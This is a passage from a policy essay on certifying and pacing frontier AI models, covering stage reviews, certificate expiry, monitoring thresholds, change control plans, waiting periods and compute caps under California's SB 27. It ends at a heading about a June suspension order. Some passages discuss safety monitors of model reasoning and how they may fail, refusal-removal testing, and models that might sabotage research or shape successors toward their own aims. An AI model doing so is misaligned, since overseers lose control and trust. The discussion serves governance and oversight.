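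In November OpenAI described its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, models train in isolated environments without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. Before and during use by staff, the company shifts its emphasis to testing whether the model behaves as intended and monitoring what it does. For release, it adds protection against misuse by the public.

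Most laws do not require a review before staff use. OpenAI does require one, but it conducts the review itself. Under its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The criterion is that the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, which gives management a good deal of discretion over what counts as sufficient.

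At the policy's High threshold, the company must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model. At the Critical threshold, it also needs them during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold, because of its cyberattack capabilities. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

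OpenAI had warned earlier that Astra might reach this level. Such a warning should be enough for a certification regime to require the safeguards, because waiting for proof would mean going without them during the most dangerous weeks.

### Who may say no in the United States

In early May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. Some officials were talking publicly about an "FDA for AI". But Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that both the May draft of the president's order and the final version explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

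President Trump called off the signing of the draft order on 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a narrower order on 2 June.

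The order does create some of the procedures that a licensing system would need. The National Security Agency runs classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The government uses these tests to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then ask whether its model qualifies and work with officials to choose the first outside users alongside the 30-day review, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

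If a threshold is secret, developers can't train their models to stay just below it, but they also can't plan for it. A regime could keep the test questions secret while publishing the ability they measure and the threshold score.

The same month, Amodei called for compulsory testing and a government power to stop a release in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He had not supported this earlier because, he writes, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. Anthropic instead supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices. Amodei thinks the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model show that compulsory testing is now needed, and that the FAA is the right example to follow.

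Under his proposal, an independent tester would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. If the government found the risks unacceptable, it could block the model or reverse its release. It couldn't use this power for any other purpose, and the law would need safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

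Amodei's proposal is less strict than *Certified Safe*, although both follow the same regulatory model. It doesn't require developers to get permission to train. It is also unclear whether the government or the developer has the burden of proof at release. If the government must find that a model is too dangerous in order to block it, the developer can release the model while the government is undecided. But Amodei also writes that the authorities should block models that don't meet "high standards of safety", which suggests that the developer has to show that its model meets them.

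Senate negotiators were working on a similar power in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text and had yet to settle how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

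The right to go to court is important when an official can destroy the value of a company's product. But an ordinary lawsuit could easily last longer than a model stays competitive, so the right would do little good without a fast hearing. The court would also need a written criterion to judge the decision against. Otherwise it could do little more than ask whether the official had been reasonable.

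OpenAI also wants public bodies to be able to evaluate models before deployment, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October. So the leading companies and some senators agree on testing, but they have not agreed on what should happen after a bad result.

### Delay, large companies and open models

Approval can be slow. Clinical trials of a new drug can take a decade in total, and *Certified Safe* acknowledges that approval rules have held back nuclear energy in the United States. This may be why officials kept the review in the June order short. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* suggests that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry.

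*Certified Safe* replies that most of the work can happen while the model trains, which takes months anyway. Only the tests that need the finished model, and the board's final decision, would add to the wait. Even so, if a model would lead the market for six months and the final review takes six weeks, the developer loses about a quarter of that lead. Customers also have to wait, including security teams that would use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

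A firm deadline for the regulator's decision would help, provided the rules specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would reward a developer for submitting more evidence than officials can read, while automatic refusal would punish the developer for the regulator's delay. A reasonable compromise might be to let the developer serve a limited group of vetted customers until the regulator decides.

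China's experience doesn't show how much delay is necessary. Its companies produce new models quickly even though they must meet pass marks, but this could be because the tests take little effort to run or because nobody enforces them strictly.

Critics also fear that approval would protect large companies from new competitors. A big developer can pay a department to deal with the regulator, and it learns from each application. *Certified Safe* notes that companies with many products tend to get approval faster and with less evidence. Large companies may also help to write the rules. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud all helped to draft China's standard, along with universities, state bodies and some smaller companies.

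*Certified Safe* considers this a shallow problem because only very expensive projects would need approval and the government could subsidise new applicants, perhaps with fees from the industry. The claim that only very expensive projects would need approval conflicts with the proposal's own forecast about compute. If a model that needs certification costs $1 million to train in 2028, many small companies will need certification. The regulator would have to either raise the threshold, which might miss dangerous models, or find a much cheaper process for small applicants. Subsidies would pay for the paperwork but wouldn't shorten the wait, which hurts a company with one product more than a company with ten.

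Models with published weights are the hardest to fit into a certification regime. A deployment card can require monitoring and a shutdown procedure, but a developer can't monitor or shut down copies on other people's computers. Taken literally, such conditions would forbid publishing a certified model's weights. Supporters of open models object that outside researchers need the weights to study how models work and fail, and that businesses want models that no supplier can withdraw.

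*Certified Safe* covers this only briefly, but it recommends separate requirements for open release, and tests that use the methods people will have once the model is out. For published weights, those methods include further training to remove the model's refusals. A model could get permission if it still can't do serious harm in these tests, but not if it is safe only because of its safeguards.

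The Chinese standard instead regulates the service. A company that runs a public chatbot must meet the pass marks regardless of who made the model, whereas a developer that only publishes weights doesn't seem to be a service provider under the standard's definition. This works well enough for controlling what the public reads, but it doesn't stop a criminal from downloading the weights and running them in private.

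A regime could also decide in two steps, first letting a developer offer the model from its own servers, then deciding after several months of real use whether the developer may release the weights. The regulator would then know about many of the model's misuses and faults before allowing a release that can't be reversed. Researchers and businesses would have to wait for the weights, and the rule wouldn't apply to a company abroad that published an equally capable model in the meantime.

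## Continuing: expiry, monitoring and changes to a certified model

A model that runs on its developer's servers can change every week as the developer trains it further, adjusts its filters and connects it to new tools. At that rate, the model would go through about 208 versions during a four-year certificate, and the certification body might have tested only the first. People also keep finding new ways around safeguards, so a model can become less safe even if its developer changes nothing.

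A regime can give the certificate an end date, require the developer to report how the model behaves in use, and decide which changes need a new approval. It probably needs all three, because an end date may be years away, monitoring finds a problem only once it has begun, and a rule about changes doesn't cover a new method of attack.

### Certificates that run out

Under the EU's AI Act, a certificate for a high-risk AI system lasts at most five years if the system belongs to a regulated product, such as a medical device, and at most four if it serves one of the uses that the Act lists. *Article 44* allows extensions of the same length, but only after a new assessment. If the body that issued the certificate finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline that the body sets.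 The Act requires only that this deadline be "appropriate". The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal.

These rules cover fewer systems than they seem to. Providers assess most of the listed uses themselves, so they have no outside certificate that could expire. The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the Commission had proposed.

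An end date puts the burden of proof on the developer. Without one, the certification body would have to find a fault, explain it and defend its decision on appeal before it could end a certificate, and it may not have the staff to look for faults. Under Article 44, the body can act on a fault before the end date, but the certificate expires on that date even if the body hasn't proved one.

A slow regulator can undo this advantage. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a company that applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity keeps the licence until the agency decides. That is fair to a company that has done nothing wrong, but if the agency has a long backlog, the licence has no real end date. A regime for frontier models could limit the extension to, say, 60 days, and to the version and customers that the certificate already covers.

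A four-year certificate is probably too long for a frontier model. By its end, attackers would have tools that didn't exist when the certification body ran its tests, including better AI models. But shorter certificates take more staff time. If a full review takes a team six weeks and certificates last six months, ten models need 120 team-weeks a year, which would keep more than two teams busy all year. Under that pressure, renewal could become a formality in which the developer resubmits its old results. Requiring new test questions and new attackers for every renewal would help prevent this.

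### What the developer has to report

The EU's voluntary code of practice for the riskiest general-purpose models already includes something like renewal. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. If the model is among the company's most capable on the market, the company must update the report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as about as safe as an accepted reference model, or safer.

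Between updates, the company must monitor the model in use. The code suggests methods such as user reports, rewards for finding faults, and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. In most cases the company must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. This lets evaluators keep testing what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

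The code doesn't set any values that would reopen the decision. Instead, the company must list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. This is close to a decision trigger, but the company writes it and can write it vaguely. A certification body could insist on numbers. For a model open to the public, the list might look like this, with illustrative values:

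| Figure | How often | Value that reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful test requests that get past the safeguards | Weekly | More than 1 in 1,000 |
| Dangerous actions by AI agents that monitors block, per million actions | Weekly | Twice the average of the previous three months |
| Number of users | Monthly | More than the certificate assumed |
| Time that new expert testers need to get around the safeguards | Quarterly | Less than 40 hours |

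When a monitored figure crosses its limit, the first response should take little effort, because some figures will cross their limits by chance. A figure checked weekly, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, produces about one false alarm every two years, and ten such figures produce about five a year. A rise in blocked actions may also mean only that the monitors have improved. The certification body could allow a few days for a recheck before it begins a full review.

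A company that follows the code must report serious incidents by a deadline that depends on the harm. It has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The first report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, but the root cause analysis can come later. A certification body will therefore often have to decide whether a model may stay in use before anyone knows why it failed.

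For high-risk systems, the AI Act sets similar reporting deadlines of two, 10 and 15 days, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes another rule that bars a provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation until it has told the authorities. This would be awkward for a developer that changes its model every week and wants to fix faults the same day. Keeping an exact copy of every released version, including its filters and tools, would let the developer repair the public version without destroying evidence.

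In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. Singer and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Neither state issues a permit that officials could reconsider after a report, so they can learn of a dangerous fault without having to decide anything. The EU code gives serious incidents and near misses as examples of grounds for redoing the model's report.

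### When a change makes a new product

The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. In the Act as published (European Union, 2024), the duty applies even if the current user keeps the system.

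*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank CERRE, applies the definition of substantial modification to software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs in shops. If the employer starts using it to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews, the modification is probably substantial. Other cases are much less clear. The employer might retrain the software on the past year's applications, which could make it less accurate for some groups. It might lower the score needed for the shortlist through a setting the vendor provided, without changing the code or the data. Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the product with a newer one.

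Whether a change requires reassessment often depends on what the provider wrote in the first assessment. A broad assessment takes more work than a narrow one but allows more changes later without reassessment. CERRE warns against defining a significant change so broadly that companies stop improving their products to avoid the paperwork. The rules for older systems already discourage improvements somewhat, because a system that reaches the market before the high-risk requirements apply can generally stay there without meeting them as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

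A narrow definition lets small changes accumulate. If a rule ignores any update that raises a hacking score by less than 3 points, ten updates of 2 points each could raise the score by 20 points without a review. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. A simpler safeguard would be to compare every new version with the certified version as well as the previous one.

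The comparison also needs a suitable measure. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose scoring both versions on several broad abilities and adding up the differences. This is reasonable for deciding whether a model is new, but it could mislead a safety regulator. Suppose one update raises four harmless abilities by 6 points each, and another raises only hacking, by 20. The first has the larger total (24 against 20), but the second matters far more. A limit on the largest change in any dangerous ability would catch the second update.

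The study also describes comparing the two versions' answers question by question, which can reveal changes that don't show up in an average. For example, after an update a model might still refuse 99% of harmful requests but comply with a different 1%.

Neither measure fixes the main problem in applying the Act's definition to a frontier model. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose and usually no earlier assessment to compare it with. A certificate for such a model would have to create the baseline by recording the tools, safeguards, computing allowance and users that the tests assumed.

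### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get approval for future changes to a medical device at the same time as the device itself. To do this, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA approves both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that this may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve.

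One of CERRE's examples is a hospital tool that estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications from surgery. Its maker retrains it on data from newer patients under a plan of this kind. The plan might go as follows, though these details are invented.

The maker may retrain the tool every quarter on recent records from similar hospitals. The tool must keep the same inputs, outputs and purpose, so adding medical scans or using it for children would need a new application.

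The maker tests the old and new versions on the same 20,000 patients, none of whom appear in the training data. The new version must identify at least as many of the patients who had serious complications as the old one, and may be no more than 2 percentage points worse for any age group. If it passes, three hospitals use it for a month before the others get it. If it fails, the old version stays in use.

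To assess the impact of a change, the maker lists what could go wrong, such as better results for elderly patients hiding worse ones for younger patients, and names the test that would detect each problem.

The 2-point limit is hard to check with few patients. Suppose the tool identifies 80% of patients who go on to have complications, and the test includes only 40 such patients in one age group. The estimate for that group could be off by about 12 points in either direction. Getting it within 2 points would take roughly 1,500 patients with complications. Comparing both versions on the same patients reduces that number somewhat.

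Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to calculate in advance how far additional training could change a model's behaviour. A change control plan partly avoids this problem, because the maker only has to specify the tests that each new version must pass. But the tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, which is a much smaller share for a frontier model than for a tool that produces one risk score.

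A plan can also miss effects on other products. In CERRE's example, the hospital sends the risk score to another company's ward monitor, which raises the alarm sooner for high-risk patients. Suppose the old version rated 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and the new one rates 120. Eighty fewer patients in every 1,000 then get the earlier alarm, although nobody has changed the monitor or tested it with the new scores. The plan should require the maker to warn the owners of connected products before the scores shift by more than a stated amount.

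### A frontier model that keeps changing

Suppose a certification body approves a frontier model for 2,000 vetted business customers. The certificate allows conversation and document search, with up to 1 million tokens per task and a particular set of filters. Over the next year the developer wants to train the model further, let it run code and use websites, allow 20 million tokens per task, and open it to the public.

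The *Safety & Security Chapter* lists further training, new tools and more computing power at run time as possible reasons to update a model's report. Wider access would count as another listed reason, a change in how people use the model. If the change is deliberate, the company must complete a full risk assessment before releasing it. This is stricter than the cyberattack clause given earlier, which lets the public use a changed model for up to a week before the test. But the duty applies only if the change materially undermines the company's argument for the model's safety, and the company judges whether it does.

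*Further training.* A change control plan could cover weekly updates that pass a fixed set of quick tests. Certification should reopen if a dangerous ability exceeds the level for which the body approved the safeguards, or if the developer starts a kind of training outside the plan, such as rewarding the model for successful hacking. Testing the bare model, without its tools and safeguards, is most useful here because the model itself has changed. But this test can miss safeguards that no longer suit the model. For example, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning may stop working well if further training makes that reasoning harder to follow, so the developer should retest the monitor with each new version.

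A new tool may let a model carry out an attack it could previously only describe. Repeating the bare-model test would not reveal this, because adding a tool leaves the weights unchanged. Certification should reopen when a tool lets the model act in the outside world, for instance by running code with internet access, making payments or launching training runs. Launching training runs also raises the separate issue of limits on building successors. A tool that only looks up train times could stay within the plan. The certificate should specify what tools may do, because another company may own a tool and expand its functions without telling the developer.

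Giving a certified model more computing time per answer can make it more dangerous without changing its weights. Suppose the model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, and its computing allowance rises from enough for one attempt to enough for 20. If the model can recognise when it has succeeded, its chance of completing the task rises to about 64%. Certification should reopen when the allowance exceeds the largest one the testers used. A developer that expects to raise the allowance later can avoid a second review by paying for larger tests at the start.

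Widening access can raise the risk without changing the product, so even a test of the complete product would miss the increase. If one person in 100,000 would try to misuse the model, the 2,000 vetted customers probably include nobody who would, whereas 10 million members of the public include about 100. If each of them makes 50 attempts and one harmful request in 1,000 gets past the safeguards, about five attempts succeed. Opening a restricted model to the public should therefore always reopen certification, but adding customers of a kind the body has already approved need not, up to a stated number. Publishing the weights would need a separate start decision.

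The effects of the changes also multiply. If each of the four doubled the expected number of successful attacks, together they would multiply it by 16, even though each might look tolerable alone. The body should test the complete product with every planned change in place, and set a limit for the combination.

A developer that discovers a gap in its filters should close it the same day, without waiting for approval. The regime could let changes intended only to strengthen safeguards take effect immediately, provided that the developer tests them within a week and keeps the previous version in case a change makes something else worse.

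## Limits on the pace of further development

A developer could keep all its certificates valid and still build new models faster than anyone can check them. If each model helped to build its successor in half the time, reviewers would have half as long to examine each one as they had for the last. In the second half of 2026, several people proposed limiting the speed of development, usually calling this "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, contrasts pacing with a pause, since development continues but somebody chooses how fast. He complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack ideas that supporters don't hold, and supporters promise benefits that won't appear.

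Two mechanisms are now specific enough to examine. A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to develop further models. A research compute cap limits the share of its computing power that a company may use to make models more capable.

### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law based on five principles. It still rejects a pause, because Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes people can build it safely.

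The principles Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter post *AI* would require companies at or near the frontier to assess a model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally. Government or licensed private testers could block internal training as well as releases, which goes further than the law Amodei proposed in June. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. The principles also include a waiting period.

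Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI models write code for filtering training data, as they have for years. At the other, which he calls "full RSI", models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. To keep companies away from full RSI, he suggests a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. During the wait, a developer could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable, according to the passage Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

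Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of future models, though it may use it for safety and security work. The commitment still allows its researchers and older models to work on the next generation during that time. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

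Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's safeguards. Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the delay. It let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. In that respect the delay is stricter than the 14-day wait, which has a fixed end, although Anthropic alone decides whether its progress is satisfactory.

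### How much a wait slows a chain of models

In the simplest case, every model takes 60 days to build, and the newest model does all the research for the next. A 14-day wait lengthens each generation to 74 days, and a 90-day wait lengthens it to 150. In a year, the company would complete six generations with no wait, about five with a 14-day wait, and between two and three with a 90-day wait.

A waiting period has a larger effect if AI speeds up the research. The table gives the number of days until the sixth model may start work on a seventh. In the right-hand column, the first model takes 60 days, and each later model takes half as long as the one before.

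| Waiting period | Every model takes 60 days | Each model takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 118 |
| 14 days | 444 | 202 |
| 90 days | 900 | 658 |

A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four, however fast the research becomes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore expects waiting periods to be most useful after AI has fully automated research. The group's *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says a compute cap would slow research sooner.

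The calculation leaves out the work that continues during the wait. Suppose a new model does research twice as fast as its predecessor. During a 14-day wait, the old model does work that would have taken the new one seven days, so the company loses only seven days. With a 90-day wait it loses 45. If the new model is only 10% faster, the losses fall to about one day and eight days. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, but that figure compares work done with AI to work done without it, and the advantage of one model over the previous one is presumably smaller.

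The calculation also assumes that nobody can start building the next model until the wait is over. But a developer could use the wait for a pretraining run it had already planned, and might lose no time. The calculation also doesn't account for rivals that don't wait, or for whether anyone uses the extra time to make the next model safer.

Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, calls the 14-day promise lame. He supposes that the company is six generations away from losing control of its models and makes no progress during the waits, in which case they add 84 days. Work would continue during the waits, so the real delay would be shorter, and he is right that two weeks add very little time. Amodei argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting on the next generation. The experiment may be more useful as preparation for a longer wait, because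 Anthropic has to build the controls that keep a new model away from capability research, and a 90-day wait would need the same controls.

Some proposals go much further. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only about nine months after it finishes training. This would slow development and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims. Lorica is unconvinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a model is used for AI research, because a model that behaves well with customers might still be dangerous once it can reach the systems a lab uses for research and training. He considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

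One response to that objection is to attach a condition to the wait. The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for particular kinds of automated research that could pose severe risks. A company that exceeded one would have an incentive to move resources into spreading the use of AI or making automated research safer. A certification regime could combine time and evidence by keeping a new model out of capability research until at least 60 days had passed and evaluators had finished testing whether it would sabotage the work.

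### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. California's attorney general is one of its sponsors. The bill would impose a waiting period and a research compute cap, starting on 1 April 2027.

The California bill applies these limits to companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion, including staff pay, on frontier research and development in the previous 12 months. Becker said this would cover the five labs moving fastest but didn't name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Amodei's June proposal used the same compute figure but required either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The spending test covers well-funded companies without revenue, which a revenue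 test alone would miss.

Under the cap, a covered developer could use no more than a certain percentage of its compute for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. Under the waiting period, the developer could not use a new model internally to automate that research, or use the model's output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. The developer could still train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security.

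The waiting period starts when the model's weights last change. If a developer updates a model every week, each update starts a new wait, so with a 90-day period the developer's researchers would always be using a version at least 90 days old. Anthropic's wording, which refers to training a model "that advances the frontier", leaves more room to argue that a small update doesn't count.

The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the number of days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. A 16% cap would cut its research compute by three-quarters. But companies keep buying chips, and if this one doubled its total compute every year, its researchers would have the original amount back after two years. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that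 a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in AI's abilities) by a year. They think a year is probably too little, and would use it to arrange something more durable.

From July 2027 the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could impose further limits. It could delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate AI research, and require companies to use a minimum share of their compute to reduce risks. It would first have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. It would also review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reads the bill as allowing even absolute limits on how capable models may become. He endorses the bill, though a year earlier he would have been too worried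 that the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively.

The compute for a safety-work minimum can come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these options using an economic model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking compute from customers and doing most of the safety work early reduces it to 51%. No rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by more than one additional percentage point. These figures depend on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody knows, but they suggest that a safety minimum could be worth having even without a tight cap on capability research.

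The bill may never take effect. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, less than three months before the proposed start date. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a draft federal law would override state rules on AI model development for three years. Some Californian legislators want to go further than SB 27. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans.

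### Ways around the limits

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsors, but they list many weaknesses in it. Their main concern is that the bill exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A developer could train a new model just below that figure and use it for research the same day. They think such a model could probably already outperform the older, larger ones that remain available during a wait of several months.

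Whether a new model can match an older, larger one depends on how quickly training methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match one trained 90 days earlier with about 1.6 × 10^25, or nine months earlier with nearly 4 × 10^25. It would not match a much larger model. But progress seems to have been faster than that recently, and a small model can learn from a large one's outputs. Since the bill covers so few companies, legislators could drop the exemption without burdening small developers.

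The coverage test has a similar problem. Only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion, so a company could move its research to smaller models and perhaps escape the cap altogether.

The bill also lets each developer choose how to count its computing operations. Suppose a company counts operations by the maximum speed of its chips, and assigns 20% of that capacity to research and 80% to customers. If the research chips run at half their maximum speed and the customers' chips at a quarter, research gets a third of the operations performed. The company could still report 20% without lying. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every developer to use the same counting method.

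Checking the figures takes more work. Dean and Larsen would have companies log every job, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long and with what data. The companies would then classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a waiting period needs such accounts, because a developer could otherwise run the forbidden research on unmonitored computers.

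SB 27 requires monthly reports, but independent verification doesn't begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the limits start. The regulator would also have no power to audit the reports until then. At 150 days per generation, a company could build three models before anyone checked its figures.

Outsiders provide another way around the limits. A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any wait, and the results might reach the developer. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish a wait that applies only inside the company from a "uniform" one that also applies to customers. A uniform wait would close this loophole, but the developer would have to identify which customers were doing AI research.

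A developer might also break the rules and pay the fine. The maximum is $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation on each day. The bill leaves that percentage blank as well. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million a day is only 0.7% of revenue, so the deterrent depends mostly on the missing percentage.

### Defining self-improvement

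Lorica doubts that anyone could enforce a ban on recursive self-improvement without a clearer definition. He distinguishes an AI system that makes one limited improvement from one that improves the process for producing further improvements. An inspector would struggle to tell them apart, since both might involve an agent editing the same training code.

A waiting period avoids part of this problem because it requires deciding only whether a company used a particular model for a particular purpose, not whether the company has reached full recursive self-improvement. But the purpose can be unclear, as when a safety researcher asks a new model to fix a fault in software that the whole company uses for training. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely. They would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This definition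 would prevent companies from relabelling research as safety work, but under a strict waiting period it could also forbid the researcher's repair.

The August proposal by Lifland and colleagues suggests another way to keep capability research separate from safety work. Companies would publish all the code and results from the compute they report as safety work, with limited exceptions. They would then have little reason to hide valuable capability research there, because competitors could read it.

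During a waiting period, a rule about who can use a new model would probably be easier to enforce than a rule about what they use it for. The rule could allow the model to run only on systems for testing, security, safety research and customers, and bar its use by any account that can edit training code or start a training run. An auditor could check this from access logs without judging anyone's intentions. Some safety researchers also need to train models, so the regime could exempt named accounts and have the auditor read their records.

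### Competitors at home and abroad

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies have bent regulation to serve their own interests. Mowshowitz answers the same charge against the California bills by pointing out that their meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier labs, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

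That answer works well for waiting periods, which hurt the company with the best new model most, but less well for compute caps. A newcomer that had passed the $1 billion threshold but had few customers might use 90% of its chips for research. Under a 16% cap, it would have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them out, while an established company could use the freed chips to serve its customers. The company with the most chips would also keep the most research compute. A cap on the total amount of research compute would restrict the largest companies first, and they couldn't get around it by buying more chips.

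Foreign companies might not have to wait. Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, and a 90-day wait for every generation could use up much of that lead. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important American advantage is nine times as much AI compute, which will matter more as AI does more of the research. A strict research cap would keep American companies from using much of that advantage while it lasted, though they could still use the chips to run AI across the economy.

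Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This argument is more convincing for a compute cap than for a waiting period. Anthropic's commitment and SB 27 both let a developer sell a new model during the wait, so a foreign competitor could start learning from the model's answers before the developer's own capability researchers were allowed to use it.

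## Stopping: suspension, recall and emergency orders

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later a federal order led to both going offline for everyone, although the government had published no criterion for using its power to stop a model.

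### The order of 12 June

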